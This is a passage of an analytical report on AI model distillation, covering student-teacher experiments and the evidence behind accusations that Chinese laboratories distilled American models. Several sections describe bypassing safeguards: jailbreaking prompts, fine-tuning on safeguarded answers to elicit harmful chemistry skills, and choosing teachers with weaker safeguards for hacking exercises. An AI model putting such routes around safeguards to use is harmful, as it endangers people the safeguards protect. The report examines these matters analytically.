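Allouah and colleagues tested what a student could learn from the summaries that commercial providers often show instead of full reasoning traces. They used GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to teach Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They trained other copies of the student on only the questions and final answers.

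| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT | 54.78% | 14.83% |

GSM8K contains word problems for primary-school pupils. A student model trained only on questions and answers has to give the final number immediately, and it was rarely right. Training on the traces taught it to work through the problem first, which raised its score by about 50 percentage points. It could probably do most of the arithmetic already. The starting score was only 0.76%, so the untrained model may often have failed to give an answer in a usable form. The result is therefore strong evidence that a little text can bring out an ability, but weaker evidence that the text supplied it.

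On MATH, questions and answers alone produced most of the improvement, and the traces added only 0.8 to 5.1 points. A model with 3 billion weights may be unable to carry out the steps these problems need even after seeing examples, or the summaries may have left out the steps that mattered. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the model was too small, a rival laboratory can overcome the limit by using a larger student. But if the summaries left out important steps, hiding the reasoning gives a provider some protection on hard problems, though very little on easy ones.

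In another experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the same small model learned from full traces written by DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight Qwen model, itself a student of R1, and reached about 58% on GSM8K. That is better than it did with summaries from any of the three commercial models, although the difference is small and the experiments were separate. An ability that has leaked to one student can evidently pass to another without further access to the original model.

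Allouah and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the examples that seemed most useful to the student. With ordinary traces from this teacher, the student scored about two points lower than with plain training on all but one of the traces. The weighting mattered more when the teacher's outputs had been altered to hinder distillation.

### Student size and the software around the teacher

In DeepSeek's experiment, smaller Qwen students scored lower, especially on the hardest tests. From the 32-billion-weight student to the 1.5-billion-weight one, the MATH score dropped by about a tenth and the AIME score by more than half. The 70-billion-weight Llama student did worse on AIME than a Qwen student less than half its size, so size wasn't the only factor. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad set of abilities. It also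 warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well elsewhere, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

Students can also fall short when the teacher's ability comes partly from a harness, a program that calls a model many times on one problem, keeps track of the results and chooses the next prompt. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) used a harness with a model of 1.7 billion weights, which proposed many solutions separately and then combined them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, it solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A student of the same size, trained on transcripts of these runs to solve each problem in a single call, levelled off at about 36%. Giving the fine-tuning more adjustable weights added only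 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

Gai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Given a map of one-way streets, a model might be able to determine only whether one junction leads directly to another. A harness can use this model to find out whether any route joins two distant junctions. It keeps a list of the junctions reached so far and queries the model about the next ones until it reaches the destination or runs out of streets. If a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation is true, a model that has to answer in one go, after only a short chain of reasoning, cannot determine whether a route exists for every map, however much training data it has.

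An outsider can overcome this obstacle by using a larger student, and in one of the group's arithmetic tests, longer reasoning also overcame it. An outsider could also build a harness for its own student. Gai and colleagues point out that some very successful harnesses are simple loops that propose solutions, check them and discard the bad ones.

### When a weaker teacher is good enough

The strongest teacher isn't always the best one for a given student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion weights from scratch, once with each of 24 teachers. The student learned from a mixture of ordinary text and the teacher's full probabilities. A teacher less than half the student's size, and trained on less text, still improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3%. Among the teachers trained on the most text, the one the same size as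 the student improved accuracy by 4.3%, while the largest, with 8 billion weights, improved it by only 2.8%.

These differences are small, and they come from a setting with more access than an API gives. The results are consistent with the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured, in which a teacher can become too strong for its student to imitate well. The experiments by Allouah and colleagues are also consistent with it, since all three of their commercial teachers were cheaper models whose providers also offer larger ones. If the pattern holds more widely, a provider that withholds its best model but serves a slightly weaker one still gives small students most of the help they can use. These results are less informative about a rival laboratory whose own model is already close to the weaker one.

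### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

R1 didn't get its reasoning ability by copying another model's traces, according to DeepSeek. The company first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, R1-Zero made 16 attempts, and a program rewarded those with the correct answer, along with a smaller matter of format. DeepSeek then compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of its group:

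A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so A is 0 for each and the model learns nothing from the question.

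The method compares attempts that the model being trained is likely to write. A teacher's attempts show which of the teacher's tendencies lead to right answers, but the student may have different tendencies and make different mistakes. R1-Zero was trained on 512 of its own attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Distillation can still make this stage more productive. A student that has learned from traces should fail all 16 attempts on fewer questions, so less of its practice is wasted. DeepSeek did something similar with R1 itself, fine-tuning the model on thousands of reasoning examples before starting reinforcement learning. An outsider could also use a provider's model to write the problems or grade the attempts, but it would still need computing power for the attempts and have to build the tasks and checks.

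Small models seem to depend more on a teacher. In early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and that the models' answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer. A later trial with a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of that model. The distilled Qwen student of the same size scored 55.5%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond what people can do may still need stronger starting models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation alone can explain a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

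### Safeguards and dangerous abilities

A provider trains its model to refuse some requests and may also put filters around it. A distiller may keep only the useful answers, because refusals teach the student nothing about the tasks the distiller cares about, and the student then has little chance to learn to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models, states that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, so independent evidence is valuable.

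In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student on the outputs of a medical model. The student answered harmless questions similarly to its teacher. On harmful requests it gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the model the student had started from. The student therefore failed to acquire safeguards from its teacher and lost some of its own. Because the teacher itself gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests, the experiment shows little about students of a well-protected frontier model.

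The loss may also have more to do with fine-tuning than with distillation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. It also cites a team that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight Llama model for less than $200. Anyone who holds a student's weights could do the same, so safeguards that did transfer would offer little protection against a determined user. They would matter more for ordinary users, but the student's developer can add its own safeguards for those users. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

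Distillation may pass on dangerous abilities more easily than safeguards. The experiments in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) used a frontier model's apparently harmless answers about chemistry to fine-tune open-weight models that no longer refused requests. The students became better at giving instructions for extremely harmful tasks. To help separate the frontier model's contribution from the effect of extra training, the researchers also trained models on answers that the open-weight models had written themselves. They say the technique only partly bypasses the frontier model's safeguards.

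This result can be reconciled with the finding of Gudibande and colleagues that students don't improve on tasks outside their training data. Dangerous chemistry uses much of the same knowledge and technique as harmless chemistry, and the open-weight models had already learned a good deal of chemistry. A provider that blocks dangerous questions can therefore still pass on part of a dangerous ability by answering related, legitimate ones. It is less clear how far this extends to other fields.

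Anthropic is most concerned about biology and cybersecurity. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, and that people could use these models to cause significant harm in both fields. For each field it refers to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes. These attempts are good evidence that some people want this kind of help from a capable model, but they don't measure how much biological or cyber ability a student gains from Claude's answers, and still less how much it would gain from answers on other subjects. The chemistry experiment is more direct evidence that such a transfer can happen.

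### From small students to frontier ones

All of these students were far weaker than the leading models of their time, so they had a lot of room to improve. A frontier laboratory's model has usually been through extensive reinforcement learning. It may already solve most problems without a teacher, and the teacher may fail on the rest, in which case the gain would be smaller than in DeepSeek's experiment. The gain could also be larger, because the laboratory could collect far more than 4 billion tokens, choose prompts on which its own model fails, and add the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek left out.

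To measure the gain properly, a laboratory would have to train a leading model twice, with and without another company's outputs, and spend the same amount each time. DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters comes closest, but it used one reinforcement learning recipe and a student well below the frontier. A full-scale version would be very expensive, and a company that had taken the outputs without permission would also have good reason not to publish the result.

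Mathematics and programming suit distillation because a program can discard the teacher's wrong answers and mark the student's attempts. Breaking into computer networks shares some of these advantages, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. In laboratory biology, the only sure way to check an answer may be to do the experiment, so filtering the teacher's answers and letting the student practise would both cost more.

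## What AI companies and governments say they have observed

No frontier laboratory has published such a comparison, so most of what outsiders know about distillation at the frontier comes from accusations. American companies have described activity in their own account records, and the US government has made claims based on information it has mostly not published. Both have a stake in the dispute, so it matters whether each accuser counted something or only inferred it.

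### R1 and the first accusation

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft soon began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). The two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and OpenAI was investigating other parties as well as DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. The alleged offence was a breach of OpenAI's terms of service, which barred users from training their own models on its outputs, although business customers could distill OpenAI's models on its own platform.

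OpenAI and Microsoft published no account records or traffic figures. David Sacks told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation by DeepSeek but didn't describe it. Later accounts made the accusation sound firmer than it had been. A year afterwards, FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that takes a hard line on China, said both companies had claimed that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT.

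DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to a *Nature* news article republished in Scientific American as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that R1's base model, V3-Base, had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", according to the paper's supplement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of the base model's training.

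If DeepSeek's account is right, some capability leaked without anyone at DeepSeek prompting OpenAI's models. People post ChatGPT's answers online, and developers that collect web pages collect those answers too. A provider can't prevent this by checking who its customers are.

Two outside researchers assessed the denial for *Nature*. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method showed that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o1, also didn't show users its full reasoning traces, which is a practical reason to believe DeepSeek on this point.

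However, the denial is narrower than the accusation. It covers only reasoning examples from one company, not ordinary answers, grading, or models from Anthropic or Google. DeepSeek didn't publish its training data, so nobody outside could check. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on openness, gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired data, partly because the company had not fully explained where the data came from between V3 and R1, the stage when another model's answers would have been most useful. An early version of *DeepSeek-R1* described "directly prompting models" to get some of the examples that prepared the model for reinforcement learning, but didn't name those models.

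### Three companies report in February 2026

OpenAI made its next accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China that accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Citing an internal review, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. It also reported seeing networks of unauthorised resellers. According to the Taipei Times, most of the activity OpenAI described came from China and some from Russia, but the newspaper did not give the number of accounts or requests.

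The memo is reasonable evidence that people at DeepSeek used OpenAI's models and hid it. It is weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, since an engineer who only wanted programming help might also have used a router to get around OpenAI's ban on Chinese users. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, nevertheless treated distillation as settled fact, saying that Chinese companies would go on distilling American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

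Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, whose breadth suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the model's hidden reasoning. If so, the operators may have gained little despite the number of prompts. Google attributed distillation attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, none of which it named, so Chinese laboratories aren't the only ones with a reason to try it.

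Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the public dispute.

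Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same operators. It said it had traced accounts in the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers and matched request data in the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

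The pattern of requests is the best public evidence that the accounts were used for distillation. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all concerned with one narrow skill, which ordinary customers rarely do. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, and rewrite politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Outsiders cannot check the attributions, because Anthropic published its methods and conclusions but not the underlying records.

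Anthropic also wrote that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it offered no measurement, and its records could not establish the claim. The claim supported Anthropic's argument for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Critics of those restrictions cite Chinese progress as a sign that they have failed, a criticism that would be much weaker if the progress came from distillation. Toner distinguished more carefully between whether the laboratories used distillation and how much they benefited from it, finding the evidence of distillation strong but other causes of Chinese progress at least as important.

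### The White House memorandum

The US government adopted the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) gives its number as NSTM-4. Kratsios wrote that the government had information about deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China". According to the passage that Asia Times quoted, the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording prompts so that a model ignores its restrictions.

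The memorandum's description of the campaigns closely resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had published two months earlier. Readers can't tell whether the government found the campaigns independently or repeated what the companies told it. If it repeated them, the memorandum gives the accusation official weight but adds no evidence.

Kratsios also argued that the benefits of distillation might not last. He suggested that companies that had built their models on it would be in a weaker position as providers got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible for future models, because a company that loses access to its teacher model has to find another source of training material. It doesn't apply to existing models, which keep the capabilities they gained from distillation.

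### The joint advisory and its list of teachers

By June, Kratsios was more specifically accusing Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the company-level detail "unusually specific".

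For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models each company used, the skills it wanted and the approximate dates. They don't give the number of exchanges with each model or explain how they linked the traffic to either company. Their overall figure is "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests".

The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released both models before that period ended, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

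| Teacher on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
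| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which were never product names. They may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out too late to have helped train the original R1, and three or four came out after the period the agencies give. The most charitable explanation is that "R1 and V3" refers to whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and continued the V3 series until at least December, so it could have used the later models to train those versions. But the stated period would still be wrong, and the advisory doesn't specify which of the twelve models helped train which version.

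Of the listed teachers, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, and none of these writes long reasoning before it answers. They could have supplied ordinary answers, which are enough for many of the skills the agencies list, such as legal work, creative writing and answering questions. But the list includes no model from which DeepSeek could have copied R1's way of reasoning. The list is therefore consistent with what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees, even though the agencies also say the company wanted reasoning ability.

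Other entries seem hastily compiled. The agencies list eighteen models for Moonshot but count one twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. They also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to query it. MiniMax's M2 came out in October 2025, but the agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November, as one of its teachers. These errors make the advisory a poor source on which teacher contributed to which student, though they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

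### Whether distillation is the "core"

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Whether this could be true depends partly on which stage of training they mean, because "billions of tokens" is a tiny amount for the long first stage but a great deal for the later stage, in which a model learns to reason and use tools. According to Stanford CRFM, V3's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of distilled text would be less than 0.1% of that. The same ten billion would be more than twice the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1's six student models.

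To show that distillation was the core even of the later stage, the agencies would need to know how much of a company's fine-tuning data came from American models and how much that data helped. They rely instead on evidence of scale and sophistication. They describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and others that check whether a provider has tampered with the answers. This sophistication is more persuasive than the scale, because companies usually build backups of this kind for things they can't easily do without.

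But a company might depend on Claude or GPT for reasons other than training data. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its internal software, and that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. Engineers who rely on an American model for their daily work also need uninterrupted access. This use isn't distillation, though it may speed up a company's research considerably.

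The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the source of the figure, stated that the amount covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying the data would have added little to the total. GPT-4o's output cost $10 per million tokens in late 2024, so ten billion tokens would have cost about $100,000. The agencies' argument is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself, but they don't estimate that amount.

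### Anthropic's September figures

Two days after the advisory, on 10 September, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. The figures were much larger than before:

| Company | February report | September report | Average per day, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
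| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The companies' totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it accumulated in two weeks, at more than three times Moonshot's average rate. The two reports also don't show how much of the increase since February is due to more distillation and how much to better detection.

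Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. According to Anthropic, Alibaba trained three generations of its Qwen models on Claude's answers, and also used Claude to help with research on model design and to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned what went into the Qwen models. A provider monitoring requests can see what a customer asks for, and sometimes the code the customer is working on, but ordinarily can't see the customer's final training data.

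The agencies and Anthropic both name five of the same companies. The agencies also name StepFun, while Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. Their accounts are less consistent on Fable 5. The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from it to train Kimi-K3. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. It also said that the vast majority of a large sample of Moonshot's traffic went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Anthropic's account therefore doesn't confirm the agencies' allegation, though the agencies may know of requests that reached Fable by some other route.

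Zhipu's campaign is especially relevant to containing a single dangerous ability, because the company deliberately tried to distill the ability to break into computers. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect a frontier model's solutions. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and turned to another American company's best model, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

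### How the requests reach the models

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories usually go through resellers known as transfer stations, which relay their prompts. The resellers depend on large numbers of accounts opened with false identities and paid for with fake or stolen cards, and sometimes use access credentials stolen from legitimate companies. When a provider bans one account, the reseller replaces it. Anthropic said in its February report that a single network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

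This mixing makes the figures less certain. A Chinese programmer who just wants Claude's help may use the same transfer station as a laboratory collecting training data. Laboratories also share resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used to reach Claude had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has to sort the traffic by content and metadata to count one company's exchanges, and it hasn't published an error rate for that sorting.

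A laboratory can also get a model's answers without querying it. Some resellers secretly save their customers' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts. Anthropic reported that SenseTime had bought such transcripts from data vendors, which would explain why it gave no count for SenseTime. It also said that MiniMax had set up a transfer station through a shell company, and that the service offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic inferred that the service was meant to collect conversations for training, a natural inference since it is hard to see why else MiniMax would leave out its own models.

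The resale of transcripts is a serious problem for providers. Each prompt came from a real user with a real need, so nothing in it suggests distillation. The buyer also gets a varied sample of what people want from a model, which it would have trouble inventing. A reseller can sell a saved conversation any number of times, but the provider sees only the original exchange.

Some laboratories reportedly used their customers' requests as prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, presented Claude's responses to customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of programming tools. Xiaomi answered customers with its own model and later sent their conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that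 Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model partly to attract more of this traffic.

The customers probably didn't know that their material was being relayed. Anthropic found that it included working credentials for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that a user linked to the Chinese military had submitted for analysis. These companies were sending their customers' secrets to an American competitor. If Anthropic's account is right, the relaying also suggests that the companies' models still lagged behind Claude, because a company has little reason to replace its own answers with a rival's unless it thinks they are better. But the companies could also have been short of computing power, or have wanted the training data more than the better answers.

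### Replies and the charge of double standards

PC Gamer reported that China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", a response that rejects the accusation as a whole without addressing any particular part of it. DeepSeek's statements to *Nature* are much more specific, but they concern R1 and date from September 2025, so they can't address claims about what DeepSeek did in July 2026.

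Critics also say the American companies apply a double standard, because OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Engadget made this criticism in a headline within days of the first accusation. Reporting on the advisory, CyberScoop noted that frontier AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their training data.

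The comparison is fair as far as training goes. It is hard to explain why one company may learn from a novelist's work without consent, but another may not learn from that company's answers, which it may even have paid for. An American company can reply that its customers agreed to terms that forbid this, while most people who write web pages never made an agreement with anyone. But that makes distillation a breach of contract, which is a less serious charge than the "theft" in some official statements. Using stolen cards and false identities would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers.

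A student model learns as much from answers obtained lawfully as from answers obtained by fraud, so capabilities leak whether or not a provider's complaint is fair. How the answers were obtained does affect what the provider can ask a court or a government to stop.

### What an exchange count measures

The counts are good evidence that several laboratories collected large amounts of model output, intending to train on it. The laboratories concealed their activity, focused on particular skills and switched quickly to new models. Only a very large error in attribution could invalidate all of this evidence.

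They are much less informative about how much text the laboratories obtained, because a response can be a grade of a few tokens or a programming session of many thousands. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 100 tokens of output, they came to about 15 billion tokens. If they averaged 5,355, like the samples that DeepSeek used for R1's students, they came to about 800 billion. Even the lower figure is over three times the size of DeepSeek's data set, so Alibaba probably had enough text. But the experiments by Gudibande, Nie and their colleagues showed that the amount of text is a poor guide to how much a student learns from it.

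Many exchanges also teach the student model nothing new. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and most of these cleaned up text Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot relayed requests from its customers, who received an answer whether or not Moonshot saved it. The counts may instead be too low, because they leave out purchased transcripts and anything Anthropic failed to detect.

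*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American AI companies, states that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available to train it. Only the developer knows how it trained the student, so providers and other outsiders have to estimate the benefit of distillation from the student model itself and from what its developer has published about it.

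Anthropic ran its own experiments and stated in its September report that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also said that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges hardly touched on those subjects. The report does not name the models or give scores or methods for either finding.

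The campaign may not have been very expensive, so even a modest improvement could have made it worthwhile for the laboratories. At 1,000 tokens per answer and Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6, the output of all 151 million exchanges would have cost under $4 million. The prompts would have added to that cost, and stolen cards would have reduced it. By comparison, developers have reportedly spent $78 million or more on training a single frontier model.

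## Evidence from published papers, released models and the US-China gap

The evidence on how much Chinese developers gained from American models includes research papers, estimates of how much text each company collected, and tests of released models. It clearly shows that distillation is common in China, but leaves much more uncertainty about how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

### What Chinese researchers have written

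Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that the use of US AI models to train Chinese ones has spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that such reuse attracts developers who are short of computing power, because they can use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly. The university researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could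 leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

Later papers describe narrower uses. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents. These plans helped train a smaller model to write its own. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, so losing access to the newest American models would not have stopped this work.

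In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Many came from researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or the defence industry. Members of one PLA unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code, and found no significant difference between the two in accuracy, completeness or concision. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude to train a classifier that they suggested could monitor social media. These abilities are modest, but Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and give only a lower bound on what Chinese researchers can do now.

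Some of the papers are weaker evidence than Cheung's account suggests. Cheung describes one as an attempt to avoid detection in distillation attacks, but its title is about planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together, which is a different problem from copying a commercial model. Three of the endnotes also appear to be out of order. For example, the note for the paper on hidden commands in pictures of tanks cites research on watermarks.

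Cheung also cites a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which used jailbreaks to elicit statements from Chinese models about their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave answers identifying it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 gave answers naming OpenAI as its creator. Such answers fit direct distillation, but they could also come from training on web pages that contain other models' output, as DeepSeek says happened with V3's base model. Attempts to infer which models' outputs a model was trained on from the words it uses unusually often are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI mentions one that suggests DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

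Reviews like these can show which teacher models researchers used, for what purpose and roughly how. Because the reviewers were searching for distillation, their findings don't show how common it is in Chinese AI research. The reviews also contain little about the largest commercial models, whose developers have good reason to leave such details out. Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI in the summary but "not decisive" in the conclusion. The papers don't measure its overall contribution, so they can't show which description is more accurate.

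### Estimates of text and computing power

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, estimated how much text Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The two companies accounted for about 16.4 million exchanges. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each and arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption, as the first two rows of this table, which use shorter exchanges, show:

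| Tokens per exchange | Total for 16.4 million exchanges | Compared with Olmo 3's 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.8 times |
| 5,355 (the average for R1's students) | 88 billion | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 164 billion | 8 times |
| 25,000 | 410 billion | 21 times |

Lambert's range is plausible for long programming sessions, a main target of both companies, but much too high for grading. Epoch AI makes a similar estimate for MiniMax alone, multiplying 10 million exchanges by 10,000 tokens to get 100 billion. Lambert and Epoch AI both consider this many tokens enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training.

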